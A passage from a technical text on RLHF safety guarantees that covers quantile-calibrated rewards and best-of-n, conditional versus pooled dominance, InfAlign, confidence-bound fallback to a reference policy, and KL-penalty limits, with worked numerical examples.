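Optimising the logarithm of the quantile F gives exactly best-of-n with n = 1/λ + 1, because it multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to e^(ln F/λ) = F^(1/λ), and best-of-n multiplies them by a factor proportional to F^(n−1). Near the top of the range, the quantile and its logarithm differ by a nearly constant amount, so optimising the quantile itself gives approximately the same policy, here best-of-11.

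These exact results depend on accurate quantiles. Matrenok and colleagues estimated them from 1 to 20 reference responses per prompt. With one reference response, the quantile reward can only be 0 or 1, which was enough when the training responses came from a stronger model and nearly all beat the reference. When the training responses came from the reference itself, more reference responses steadily improved the results.

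On LeetCode programming problems, the method raised the average share of passed tests from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimisation. In a general chat evaluation, its advantage over the best alternative was smaller, and one of the four comparisons was a tie. These are all averages over prompts, so they don't show how many prompts got worse responses.

Quantile rewards also change what a pooled dominance test measures. In the earlier example, the new policy gained 12 or lost 10 points with equal probability, and it achieved pooled dominance because the baselines were widely spread. On the quantile scale, with ties counting half, the reference always scores 0.5 and the new policy scores 0 half the time, so it fails the test. But in the running example the reference has the same distribution in both groups, so quantiles change nothing and A's gains still hide B's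 losses. Quantiles also discard the size of differences. On a prompt where all the reference's answers are almost equally good, a trivial improvement can count as much as the difference between a wrong and a right answer elsewhere.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, calibrate rewards against the reference on each prompt in the same way, counting ties as half, so the average calibrated reward is the win rate. They then transform the reward to suit the conditions in which the developer will use the model, such as best-of-n selection or an attacker who tries n times and keeps the most harmful answer. In these two settings, they report win rates up to 3–8% higher than those of other methods.

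Such procedures preserve conditional dominance but not always pooled dominance. Best-of-n turns each curve F(t | c) into F(t | c)^n, and the attacker's choice turns it into 1 − (1 − F(t | c))^n. Both preserve the order of two curves, so a policy that dominates in every context still does so afterwards. Pooled dominance can be lost because the procedure acts on each prompt before the results are pooled. In the running example, the new policy gives fewer wrong answers overall, 14% against the reference's 20%. With best-of-3 selection by an accurate reward model, it gives a wrong answer in 0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ = 1.34% of cases, compared with 0.2³ = 0.8% for the reference.

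### Falling back to the reference

A developer can also leave training unchanged and then choose which policy answers each group. The new policy answers the groups where a test on held-out data certifies dominance, and the reference answers the rest. If the certificates are right, the combined policy dominates the reference in every group, since the two are identical wherever the reference still answers. Rare groups stay on the reference longest because it takes longest to collect enough data on them.

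HC-RLHF, an earlier method that Chittepu and colleagues describe, uses such a check for expected cost. After training, it computes an upper confidence bound on the cost from held-out data. For dominance, the check would compute upper bounds on the gap at every threshold in each group. The check becomes less reliable if the developer keeps retraining and testing against the same data. If twenty unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Each new attempt therefore needs fresh data or a stricter limit.

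For groups with almost no evidence, the developer can limit how many requests the new policy answers. If the new policy answers a randomly chosen share p of a group's requests and the reference answers the rest, the group's gap is p × D_c(t), which can never exceed p. A 2% share therefore keeps every gap at or below 0.02, however bad the new policy is, and produces the scored responses that a later test needs. This limit is too loose for severe harms. If the new policy always leaked private data, a 2% share would raise the leak rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 100.

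The KL penalty also keeps the policy near the reference, but it gives much weaker protection. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of k in one context limits the gap there to √(k/2). Best-of-4 has a divergence of about 0.64, which allows a gap of up to 0.56. Training penalises the average divergence over all prompts, so a group with 10% of traffic can have ten times the average. If the average is 0.05, the limit on the gap is 0.16 in the pool and 0.5 in that group.
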